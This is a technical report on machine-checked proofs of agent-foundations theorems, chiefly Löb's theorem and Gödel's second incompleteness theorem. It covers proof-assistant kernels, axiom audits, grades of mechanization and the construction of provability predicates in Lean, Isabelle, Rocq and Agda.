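# Machine-checked proofs of theorems in agent foundations: what exists, what is missing, and how much can be automated

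## What a proof assistant checks, and which theorems are in question

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents: how they reason about their own proofs, about each other's source code and about worlds larger than themselves. It developed alongside work on aligning artificial intelligence with human intentions, and most of its theorems first appeared with proofs on paper that other researchers checked by eye. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs mechanically. Users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program verifies every step. Researchers have long used such programs to check results in the logic that agent foundations builds on. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, date the first such work on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to Shankar in 1986. The theorems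 of agent foundations itself were formalized much later, if at all.

### A small proof in Lean

The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, HOL Light and Agda. Most are large programs with a small core, called the kernel, that checks each step of a finished proof against the rules of the system's logic. Users don't have to trust the rest of the software, such as the editor, the search tools and the automation that fills in tedious steps. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains.

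In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. Just as a real number ρ has the type ℝ, a proof h of ρ < 1 has the type ρ < 1, to use an example from *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the claimed type, which is routine computation. People rarely write these objects by hand. They give commands called tactics, which build the object while Lean displays what remains to be proved.

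Here is a theorem with a three-line proof, adapted from the course note *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026):

```lean
theorem p_or_not_p (P : Prop) : P ∨ ¬P := by
  by_cases hp : P
  · left; exact hp
  · right; exact hp
```

The top line states that for any proposition P, either P or not P. Below it, `by_cases hp : P` splits the proof into two cases, one where hp is a proof of P and one where it is a proof of ¬P. Proving either half of an "or" is enough, so `left` or `right` chooses the half and `exact hp` supplies its proof. This completes both cases, and the kernel checks the proof object that the tactics have built.

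The command `#print axioms p_or_not_p` performs an axiom audit, which lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. The output is `[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`. `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once a construction has grouped them into classes. Lean has no axiom for "P or not P", so its library derives the principle from these three. The same audit lists no axioms for the theorem that a + b = b + a for natural numbers.

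Lean's reference manual treats these three axioms as standard and benign, and Mathlib, the main library of mechanized mathematics for Lean 4, uses only these. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. The most common is `sorryAx`, which comes from `sorry`, the marker that Lean and Isabelle users put where a proof is missing. If `· sorry` replaces the last line of the example, the file still compiles, with a warning. A gap is easier to miss in a dependency, because the editor shows a tick beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. The audit catches such gaps because it checks indirect dependencies as well as direct ones. A development with no gaps is called "sorry-free".

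The audit does not detect assumptions written into a theorem's own statement, as in "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then …". This matters for much of the work on provability. The proof of such a theorem can be complete and its list of axioms clean, because a hypothesis is not an axiom. According to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026), a compiled file shows only that each finished theorem follows from the hypotheses written into it, the library and the standard axioms. To find out what a theorem assumes, one has to run the audit and also read the statement.

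People writing machine-checked proofs of any size usually cite theorems from a library, much as they would cite a textbook. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Lean's library, Mathlib, as the main reason for choosing Lean. Mathlib is a single body of mathematics with shared definitions, so someone proving a new result can usually use any part of it without translation. Isabelle's counterpart, the Archive of Formal Proofs, works more like a journal. Authors submit separate developments, editors review them, and the maintainers keep them running as Isabelle changes.

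### What acceptance by the kernel guarantees

A proof that the kernel accepts is correct if the logic is consistent and the kernel has no bug. The second condition briefly failed in 2026. The July release notes from Lean (2026) describe a flaw, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows. A later release of Lean fixed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. All three required deliberately constructed input and would not have been triggered by ordinary source code.

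The remedy is to have several programs check the same proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how that summer's bugs led to con-leche, a checker with a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to. The first major test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which rests on four findings: the statement is the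 right one, the library compiles, the code proves that statement, and several checkers accept the proof.

Mechanized logic is a much easier case. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and as a precaution it treats unreviewed AI-generated work as malicious. Saitou and Noguchi wrote their main proofs between 2023 and 2025 without AI-generated code. A kernel bug like the 2026 one is therefore unlikely to affect their proofs, and running a second checker would reduce the risk further.

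The first of the four findings differs from the others because no kernel can supply it. Lean certifies that a proof is well formed and complete, but a judge must decide whether the formal statement expresses the theorem in the source, as *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) explains in defining its task. This match is called fidelity, and a single character can break it. For example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0.

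### The questions of agent foundations

Much of the field starts from an agent that reasons about its own reasoning. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor more capable than itself. It cannot predict each of the successor's thoughts, or it would already be as capable, so it has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. By *Löb's theorem*, however, a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ. An agent that reasons in such a theory therefore cannot establish in general that even its own proofs can be trusted.

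In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs with access to each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The *FairBot theorem* states that two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle earlier.

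An agent can also know every axiom of arithmetic and not know the quadrillionth digit of π. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, since it gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one already believes. The *existence theorem for logical inductors* provides a substitute, a computable procedure that assigns prices to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss.

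The last question concerns worlds larger than the agent. Classical models of an ideal agent place it outside its environment and give it more computing power than anything inside. Such an agent cannot model a world that contains the agent itself or equally powerful rivals. The *existence theorem for reflective oracles* removes this limitation. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a randomized program is to produce a given output, even when that program consults the same oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases.

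Some researchers in AI alignment don't think the field needs these questions answered and prefer to work directly on existing systems, but whether the theorems are true doesn't depend on that dispute. The theorems fall into two groups according to what a proof assistant needs to check them. Those about logical inductors and reflective oracles require computability, probability and some analysis, whereas Löb's theorem and the results about FairBot require a precise definition of provability in arithmetic.

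### Provability as a statement about numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms are the basic properties of 0, 1, +, · and <, and the principle of induction for every formula of the language. The weaker theory IΣ₁ has induction only for Σ₁ formulas, which express that a number with some checkable property exists. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that some proof in PA ends in φ, and PA ⊬ φ means that none does.

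PA talks about numbers and has no words for formulas or proofs, so Gödel turned formulas and proofs into numbers. A toy version shows the idea. Give the symbol 0 the code 1 and the symbol = the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the number 121. A proof is a list of formulas, so with one more code as a separator it becomes a number too, usually an enormous one. Now consider the relation "n is the code of a proof of the formula with code m". A program can test it by a finite calculation, and arithmetic can express any relation of this sort. Write Prf(n, m) for the formula that does so, and ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ. Then

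□φ is the sentence ∃n Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝).

It is a Σ₁ sentence about numbers, and it is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ. (The same construction works for theories other than PA. In modal logic □ is a bare operator that obeys the same laws, with the codes left out.)

PA ⊢ φ and □φ are easy to confuse, and the difference matters in much of the subject. PA ⊢ φ is a claim about PA, made from outside it, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that PA may or may not be able to prove. Whenever PA ⊢ φ, also PA ⊢ □φ, because PA can verify the proof by calculation. But PA does not prove □φ → φ for every φ. For example, let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove this if it is consistent.

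Putting this into a proof assistant adds another level. Saitou and Noguchi describe three nested formal systems, with arithmetic's account of its own proofs inside arithmetic and arithmetic inside Lean, and call working this way hardly practical without shortcuts. Because "formalize" could refer to almost any of these steps, they reserve it for the logician's technique of expressing mathematics within a formal theory, and use "mechanize" for writing mathematics in a proof assistant so that a computer checks it. The distinction matters because "the formalized Löb's theorem" is already the name of a version of Löb's theorem that arithmetic proves about itself, which can be proved with pencil and paper. This report uses "mechanize" only in the computer sense.

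### Four grades of mechanization

"It has been done in Lean" can mean several things, and the differences are large. A theorem stands at one of four grades:

1. **Proved in full from definitions.** The kernel has accepted a proof whose only starting points are definitions, the library and the system's standard axioms.
2. **Proved from an assumed interface.** The proof is complete, but some object in it is a placeholder with a list of properties that nobody has yet derived from a construction.
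3. **Stated, with the proof missing.** The statement compiles, and a `sorry` or nothing at all stands where the proof should be.
4. **Not stated in any proof assistant.**

The second incompleteness theorem illustrates the difference between grades 1 and 2. Saitou and Noguchi first prove it for any provability predicate that satisfies certain conditions. As a theorem about arithmetic, this is grade 2, because it would hold even if no such predicate existed. They then construct the predicate in arithmetic, verify the conditions, and obtain the theorem for every consistent theory that extends IΣ₁ and whose axioms a program can recognize, which is grade 1. An earlier mechanization by O'Connor did not reach grade 1, because it assumed several facts that the proof needs as axioms. An audit reveals assumptions like O'Connor's but not conditions built into the statement, so anyone who looks only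 at the list of axioms can mistake a grade 2 result for grade 1.

The Riemann hypothesis was at grade 3 until November 2026: its statement was in Mathlib, but it had no proof. Even stating a theorem can take a lot of work when the library lacks the objects the theorem is about. Xena reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

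## Löb's theorem from three conditions on provability

Let T be a theory that can express statements about its own proofs, such as PA, and let □φ be the sentence stating that T proves φ. Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, is the following:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves that anything implies φ. So T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for exactly the sentences φ that it proves.

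Suppose an agent reasons in T, and a reliable proof checker reports that φ has a proof in T without supplying the proof. The agent can add □φ to its beliefs, but it needs □φ → φ to conclude φ. If it can derive that implication, then by Löb's theorem it could have derived φ without the report. The same obstacle faces any agent that wants to rely on proofs it has not seen, including those of a successor. Löb's theorem also makes some proofs easier, because anyone trying to prove φ in T may assume □φ. The proof that two copies of FairBot cooperate depends on this.

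### The conditions and the diagonal lemma

The proof needs only three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. Hilbert and Bernays devised the first version, which Löb simplified.

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can verify any given proof by calculation. D2 expresses inside T that a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ combine into a proof of χ. D3 is D1 stated as a sentence that T proves.

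The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, and the *diagonal lemma* supplies it. For every formula θ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ θ(⌜ψ⌝).

*Löb's Theorem in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024) gives a short proof of the diagonal lemma. The diagonalization of a formula is the result of substituting the formula's own code for its variable. A program can compute the code of the diagonalization from the code of the formula, so arithmetic has a formula dg(x, y) for "y is the code of the diagonalization of the formula with code x". Let F(x) be the formula ∃y (dg(x, y) ∧ θ(y)), and let ψ be F(⌜F⌝), the diagonalization of F. Then ψ means that the code of the diagonalization of F has property θ. Since that diagonalization is ψ, ψ is equivalent to θ(⌜ψ⌝), and T can prove the equivalence.

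To prove Löb's theorem, let θ(x) be "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ". The lemma then gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ, or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

### The derivation

Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1 |
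| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2 and line 2 |
| 4 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 8 | ψ | line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 9 | □ψ | D1, applied to line 8 |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 |

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, but can't do without it. If □ meant "true" instead of "provable", □φ → φ would hold for every φ, and the table would prove every sentence, which is Curry's paradox. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the paradox with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox and leaves Löb's theorem.

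Lines 1 to 6 prove □ψ → □φ without using the assumption, so some presentations separate them off as part of "Löb's lemma", T ⊢ □ψ ↔ □φ. For the converse, φ implies □ψ → φ, which by line 1 implies ψ, so D1 and D2 give □φ → □ψ. Thus ψ is provable exactly when φ is, and T proves this equivalence.

From here it is a small step to the internal version of the theorem, the "formalized Löb's theorem":

T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

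We prove it inside T by assuming □(□φ → φ). Since line 6 is a theorem of T, D1 and D2 give □(□ψ → φ) from this assumption. Line 1 then gives □ψ, and line 6 gives □φ. The resulting formula, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, is the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic of provability.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a special case

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The assumption becomes T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, meaning that T proves its own consistency, and the conclusion becomes T ⊢ ⊥. So any theory that satisfies the conditions and proves its own consistency is inconsistent. In this case, ψ is equivalent to ¬□ψ, Gödel's "this sentence is not provable".

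Popescu and Traytel (2026), in *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, draw the further corollary that a consistent T does not prove ¬□φ for any sentence φ. Since ⊥ implies φ, D1 and D2 give □⊥ → □φ, so a proof of ¬□φ would yield a proof of ¬□⊥. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot prove of any sentence, even 0 = 1, that PA does not prove it.

### The argument in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq

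Nothing in the table depends on how □ works internally, so someone who mechanizes the argument can take D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma as hypotheses and never mention a code number. The result is a complete proof at grade 2.

Saitou and Noguchi do this in Lean before they build a real provability predicate. They use two theories, a base theory T₀ and a theory T that contains it. Their `Provability` structure consists of a formula B with one free variable and a proof of D1 for it, in the strong form "if T ⊢ σ, then T₀ ⊢ Bσ". D2 and D3 come in as classes, which are packages of properties that a theorem can assume by listing them in square brackets. A further class, `Diagonalization`, contains a function that returns a self-referential sentence for each formula and a proof that the sentence satisfies its equation. With the assumptions gathered into one place, and slightly simplified, the Lean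 statement of Löb's theorem is:

```lean
theorem löb_theorem
    [Diagonalization T₀]      -- the diagonal lemma holds for T₀
    [T₀ ≼ T]                  -- T proves whatever T₀ proves
    {B : Provability T₀ T}    -- a formula B with D1
    [B.HBL]                   -- D2 and D3 for B
    (H : T ⊢ B σ → σ) :       -- the assumption of Löb's theorem
    T ⊢ σ
```

In the source file, most of these assumptions are in a `variable` declaration some lines above the theorem. The line that begins with `theorem` shows only H and the conclusion, so a reader has to look for the rest. An axiom audit would not list them either. The internal version has the same hypotheses except H, and its conclusion is that the base theory T₀ proves B(Bσ → σ) → Bσ.

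Popescu and Traytel (2021), working in Isabelle, assume less. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, they set out to find how little a logic needs for Gödel's theorems to apply. They leave formulas undefined and require only that substitution and free variables obey a short list of rules. The logic can be intuitionistic, so it need not include "P or not P", and two formulas may even share a code. They derive the diagonal lemma from the assumption that some formula represents self-substitution, the operation that dg expresses in Bailitis's proof.

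After proving the second incompleteness theorem in this setting, Popescu and Traytel got Löb's theorem with almost no extra work, by replacing "not" with "implies φ" throughout the earlier proofs. Like the Lean development, theirs has a base theory and a larger one, so the theorem comes in two versions. If either theory proves □φ → φ, the same theory proves φ. They remark that a stronger version, with the assumption in the larger theory and the conclusion in the base theory, seems impossible. It does fail whenever the larger theory proves some sentence φ that the base theory does not, because the larger theory then also proves □φ → φ.

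Popescu and Traytel raise the concern that nothing might satisfy their hypotheses, which would make the proof worthless. To address it, they applied part of the framework to Lawrence Paulson's existing Isabelle mechanization, which concerns a theory of finite sets. While mechanizing Jeroslow's variant of the second incompleteness theorem in their abstract setting, they also found that his published argument seems to need an assumption he never stated. The assumption is that, for two particular sentences that T proves equivalent, T also proves that if one is provable, so is the other.

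Bailitis mechanized the same argument in Rocq, assuming D1, D2, D3 and the existence of a ψ for each φ, and then looked for a □ that would satisfy these assumptions in Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction. Bailitis added an axiom that this theory can represent every function from numbers to numbers. (In Rocq's constructive logic, one can consistently assume that all such functions are computable.) The axiom yielded a formula Prov(x) that the theory proves of exactly the codes of its own theorems. That was enough for D1 and the self-referential sentences, but not for D2 or D3, which Bailitis's adviser thought might require Peano arithmetic.

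A stronger theory would not have been enough, because a formula can pick out exactly the provable sentences and still violate D2 or D3. Suppose the predicate R means "some proof of σ exists, and no proof with a smaller code refutes σ". If T is consistent, R is true of exactly the sentences that T proves. R also has Rosser's property, which means that the base theory proves ¬Rσ whenever T refutes σ. Every theory refutes ⊥, so the base theory proves ¬R⊥, which expresses the consistency of T in terms of R. Saitou and Noguchi mechanized this observation, which Japanese logicians call Kreisel's remark. By the second incompleteness theorem, R must then fail at least one of D2 and D3. To satisfy the conditions, one has to choose a suitable formula and prove facts about it inside arithmetic. Later in 2024, Bailitis's *Löb's Theorem* took a predicate with the required properties from Paulson's Isabelle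 work and proved the theorem for it.

### A sentence that contains its own quotation

Programmers know the diagonal lemma in another form. A quine is a program that prints its own source code, and Gross and colleagues start from one in Python:

```python
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

T is a template for the whole program, with a hole, `%s`, where a quoted copy of T belongs. The second line makes that copy with `repr` and puts it in the hole. In the proof of the diagonal lemma, F is the template, ⌜F⌝ is the quoted copy and ψ is the output.

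Gross and colleagues carried this over to Agda, where a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type, as in Lean. They defined small programming languages inside Agda and let □X be the type of syntax trees of programs of type X. An element of □X is then a written-out proof of X. A function from □X to X is an interpreter, because it takes a program's syntax tree and returns the program's result. If Löb's theorem holds for a language in which every program terminates, that language therefore cannot contain an interpreter for itself.

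The paper has three versions of the theorem, with successively weaker assumptions. The simplest takes twelve lines and makes Löb's theorem a primitive rule of the small language. That version proves only that the rule is safe to add. Gross and colleagues translate every program of the language into Agda, so a contradiction in the language would also produce one in Agda.

The second version, about a hundred lines long, has a real proof. It assumes the diagonal lemma as a primitive called `Quine`, which for any type-valued function f produces a type equivalent to f applied to that type's own syntax tree. It also includes D1 to D3 as rules for handling quotations. One rule quotes a finished program, another applies a quoted function to a quoted argument, and the third quotes something that is already a quotation. The proof then follows the table above almost line by line. After that, the proof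 of the second incompleteness theorem is one word, `löb`.

The third version removes `Quine` and builds the self-referential type from a counterpart of `repr`. Giving the template a type is difficult. The template is a syntax tree with a hole, and the hole takes another syntax tree with the same kind of hole, so a naive description of the template's type never ends. Gross and colleagues hide the type of the hole by pairing each template with a record of what its hole accepts, and the program checks the record before filling the hole.

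Agda accepts all of this without gaps, and the translation into Agda shows that the assumptions are consistent. But the small languages are not arithmetic. They have quotation as a primitive, whereas in PA it has to be defined from addition and multiplication, so as a proof of Löb's theorem for PA this is still grade 2. The paper leaves removing `repr` to future work.

### When provability collapses into truth

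The small languages keep a proposition and the text of its proof apart. An attempt in a forum thread about writing Löb's theorem in Haskell, a general-purpose programming language, did not. One reader proposed a much shorter version in Agda, which defined □ roughly like this:

```agda
data □_ (A : Set) : Set where
  ev : A → □ A
```

The definition makes □A a wrapper around A. The constructor `ev` gives A → □A, and unwrapping gives □A → A. Another reader pointed out that this amounts to postulating both implications for every A, which makes "provable" equivalent to "true". Participants in an earlier Haskell discussion had made the same mistake.

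Agda accepted the definition because wrapper types are legal. This one even satisfies D2, D3 and a version of D1. Agda checks that each proof has the type its author claims, but it doesn't check that □ means provability in arithmetic. This is a failure of fidelity, which a kernel can't detect.

But a wrapper cannot have a diagonal lemma. The Löb sentence would be a type L defined as □L → X. Agda forbids definitions like this, where the type being defined occurs to the left of an arrow, because they lead to contradictions. The reader found that admitting the sentence anyway made the system inconsistent, as in Curry's paradox. Popescu and Traytel mechanize Tarski's general result that a theory is inconsistent if it satisfies the diagonal lemma and has a formula T such that it proves T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ, where ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ.

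The mistake is easy to make because D1 looks like A → □A. But D1 applies only to sentences that T has proved, while a function of type A → □A has to produce □A from the assumption of A alone. For PA, the implication is also false for some sentences. Let A be the sentence that PA is consistent. A is true, but by the second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove it, so □A is false. A later revision of the reader's code dropped □A → A but kept A → □A as a postulate, so the proof that compiled was not a proof about PA.

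The Haskell program that started the thread avoids the problem by using two type constructors, `Theorem` for ⊢ and `Provable` for □. D1 becomes a function from `Theorem A` to `Theorem (Provable A)`, and no function from `A` to `Provable A` is needed. Haskell is still a poor proof checker because it allows programs that run forever, and such a program can have any type, so readers have to check for themselves that the code terminates. The confusion can hardly arise in Saitou and Noguchi's Lean code, since a sentence σ is data, `T ⊢ σ` is a Lean proposition about it, and B has to be a formula that takes the code of σ as its argument.

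## Building the provability predicate inside arithmetic

The derivation of Löb's theorem takes ten lines because it assumes three properties of □ without constructing it. Proving the theorem for PA itself requires writing □ as a formula of arithmetic and proving that the formula has these properties, which is far more work. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025) reports 60 lines for an Isabelle proof of Löb's theorem that starts from a finished predicate. The proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* (O'Connor, 2005) took almost 45,000 lines, even though that theorem requires neither D2 nor D3.

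### What each condition demands of arithmetic

Each instance of D1 concerns one known proof, which PA can check by calculation. For D2, PA has to prove a statement about arbitrary proofs, namely that whenever x codes a proof of φ → χ and y codes a proof of φ, some z codes a proof of χ. On paper, one joins the two lists of formulas and writes χ at the end. In PA, x and y are variables, so this argument requires a definition of joining for coded lists and a proof by induction that the result is again a proof.

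Bailitis and colleagues use an example to show that proving every instance of a statement isn't enough to prove the general statement. Suppose a formula S(x, y) represents the successor function, in the sense that for each number n, PA proves that S(n, y) holds exactly when y = n + 1. PA then proves S(0, 1), S(1, 2) and every other instance, but it doesn't follow that PA proves ∀x S(x, x + 1).

Proving D3 means formalizing the argument for D1 inside PA. PA has to prove that if some x codes a proof of φ, then some y codes a proof of □φ. O'Connor considers this the hardest of the three conditions. D3 is usually derived from *formalized Σ₁-completeness*, the principle that PA proves σ → □σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ. D3 is a special case because □φ is a Σ₁ sentence.

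The natural way to prove the principle is by induction on how σ is built up. But the parts of a sentence usually have free variables, and then the principle makes no sense as it stands. In □(x + y = z), the code ⌜x + y = z⌝ is one fixed number, and x is only a letter in the formula it codes. The statement that PA needs is

x + y = z → □(ẋ + ẏ = ż),

where ẋ is the numeral for whatever number x happens to be. PA proves this by induction on y. When y is 0, the equation ẋ + 0 = ẋ follows from an axiom. After that, a few extra lines turn a proof of ẋ + ẏ = ż into a proof of the equation with y + 1 and z + 1. "There is a proof of this equation" is a Σ₁ statement, so the induction available in IΣ₁ is enough. Multiplication, the order relation, the connectives and the quantifiers need similar treatment. The lecture notes *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) describe D3 for IΣ₁ and PA as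 relatively straightforward but technically laborious.

### O'Connor's codes

O'Connor worked in Coq, now called Rocq, and coded formulas with Cantor's pairing function. This function maps each pair (a, b) to a different number, a + (1 + 2 + … + (a + b)). For example, (2, 1) becomes 2 + 6 = 8. Each way of building a formula has its own number, and a formula's code pairs that number with the codes of its parts.

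O'Connor used Gödel's β-function to represent a list of any length by two numbers, x and y. The entry at position i is the remainder when x is divided by 1 + (i + 1)y. This can be defined in arithmetic because it needs only addition and multiplication. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that suitable x and y exist for every list.

Substitution caused the most trouble. Putting a term into a formula sometimes requires renaming a bound variable first. The renamed formula can have a larger code than the original, so a recursion that relies on codes getting smaller fails. O'Connor solved this by coding the entire tree of recursive calls as one number, computing an upper bound on that number, and searching for it below the bound.

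The end product was `checkPrf`, a function that decides whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another. O'Connor proved that NN, a weak theory with nine axioms, can represent this function. The incompleteness theorem then holds for every consistent theory that contains NN, has a decidable set of axioms and can represent that set. PA is an example, and Coq can prove that PA is consistent.

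None of this proves the second incompleteness theorem. Informally, the second theorem holds because PA can prove the first, and O'Connor's Coq proof of the first doesn't show that PA can prove it. The paper recommends proving the derivability conditions instead, and O'Connor had prepared for this by writing the formulas for `checkPrf` and similar functions in Σ₁ form. Saitou and Noguchi report that O'Connor's code for the second theorem takes several of the necessary facts as axioms.

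### Paulson's finite sets and Bailitis's extension

Lawrence Paulson avoided coding with numbers by proving his result in Isabelle for HF, a theory of hereditarily finite sets. These are the empty set and all finite sets whose members are hereditarily finite. Pairs and lists are sets of this kind, so the proof doesn't need the β-function or the Chinese remainder theorem.

Paulson defined a provability predicate, `PfP`, and proved all three conditions for it without adding axioms to Isabelle. In *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), he notes that D2 seems clear from the definition, but that every detail still needs low-level steps in HF's own proof calculus. He had already proved, reasoning about HF from outside, that true Σ sentences are provable, and D3 is the internal version of that theorem. D3 as stated is not general enough to prove by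 induction, for the reason given above, so Paulson introduced "pseudo-codes", in which some variables remain variables.

Bailitis's *Löb's Theorem* builds on this predicate. The main statement, with Isabelle's symbols written out, is:

```isabelle
theorem Loeb:
  assumes "ground_fm α" "{} ⊢ PfP «α» IMP α"
  shows "{} ⊢ α"
```

Here `ground_fm α` means α has no free variables, `«α»` is the code of α, `IMP` is HF's implication, and `{}` means no hypotheses beyond HF's axioms. The proof follows the ten-line derivation. D3 takes one line because Paulson's work already contains what it needs, and the proof of D2 adapts one of his proofs. This development was awaiting a decision from the Archive of Formal Proofs in June 2025, and the Archive now includes it.

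This is Löb's theorem at grade 1, but for HF rather than PA. Logicians know how to translate between HF and arithmetic, so the difference is minor in a pen-and-paper proof. In a proof assistant, someone would have to mechanize the translation before the theorem applied to PA.

### The unfinished route in Rocq

Bailitis had also tried to prove Löb's theorem for arithmetic directly, but the predicate obtained from the axiom about representing functions was not enough for D2 or D3. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, Bailitis (2024) calls such a predicate external. With an internal predicate, PA can also prove its own rules of deduction as implications, as in D2. The axiom cannot provide an internal predicate because it guarantees facts only about individual numerals, as in the successor example.

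So Bailitis constructed a candidate by hand, in a version of PA with extra symbols. These include functions for the empty list, adding an entry, joining two lists, finding a list's length and looking up an entry. Another function forms the code of an implication, and a new predicate picks out the axioms. In this extended theory, a proof of y is a list that ends in y and in which every entry is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries by modus ponens (from φ → χ and φ, infer χ).

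In the thesis, submitted in August 2024, Bailitis mechanized D1 and D2 for this predicate but left D3 unproved. The proof of D2 took about 400 lines. Slides for a June 2025 talk by Bailitis and colleagues still list D3 as future work, along with the question of whether to keep the extra symbols. Proving D3 would complete the theorem for the extended theory. Transferring the theorem to PA itself would also require showing that PA can define the added functions and prove their properties.

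A Lean proof of the second incompleteness theorem for arithmetic had been complete for nine months at the time of the slides, which list Paulson's proof as the only mechanization of the theorem.

### Arguing in a model

Saitou and Noguchi write almost no derivations in arithmetic. They rely instead on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. A model of IΣ₁ is any collection of objects, with its own 0, 1, +, · and <, in which the axioms of IΣ₁ are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, and others also contain elements larger than every ordinary natural number.

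To show that IΣ₁ proves φ, Saitou and Noguchi take an arbitrary model V and prove in Lean that φ is true in V. The completeness theorem, which their project has also mechanized, then supplies the derivation. Inside V they can reason as mathematicians usually do, with Lean's tactics and Mathlib's algebra. The project's guide, Formalized Formal Logic, illustrates the method with exponentiation, for which arithmetic has no symbol:

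1. Define in Lean what it means for two elements x and y of a model to satisfy y = 2ˣ.
2. Write an arithmetical formula, `exponentialDef`, and prove that it defines this relation in every model.
3. Prove that in every model of IΣ₁, each x has such a y.
4. Conclude by completeness that IΣ₁ ⊢ ∀x ∃y `exponentialDef`(x, y).

Even here, the formula in step 2 is long and hard to read because it has to define exponentiation using only addition, multiplication and bounded quantifiers.

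V may contain elements beyond the ordinary natural numbers, so Lean's induction on natural numbers doesn't apply to it. Proofs about V must instead use the induction axioms of IΣ₁, which cover only Σ₁ predicates. Each use of induction therefore requires a proof that the predicate has a Σ₁ definition. Saitou and Noguchi set up Aesop, a proof-search tool for Lean, to find most of these proofs automatically.

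This method uses the completeness theorem, which shows that a derivation exists but doesn't construct it. Saitou and Noguchi acknowledge that building the derivations directly would still be worthwhile, since the operations on syntax are constructive and work in much weaker theories than IΣ₁.

### Sets as binary digits

To talk about formulas and proofs, one needs finite sets and lists. Saitou and Noguchi obtain them from the binary digits of numbers. They define

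x ∈ y if and only if the digit at position x in the binary expansion of y is 1,

counting positions from the right, starting at 0. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so it represents the set {0, 2, 3}, and 0 represents the empty set. The members of a set are numbers and so represent sets themselves, which means that this coding, due to Ackermann, reproduces Paulson's hereditarily finite sets within arithmetic.

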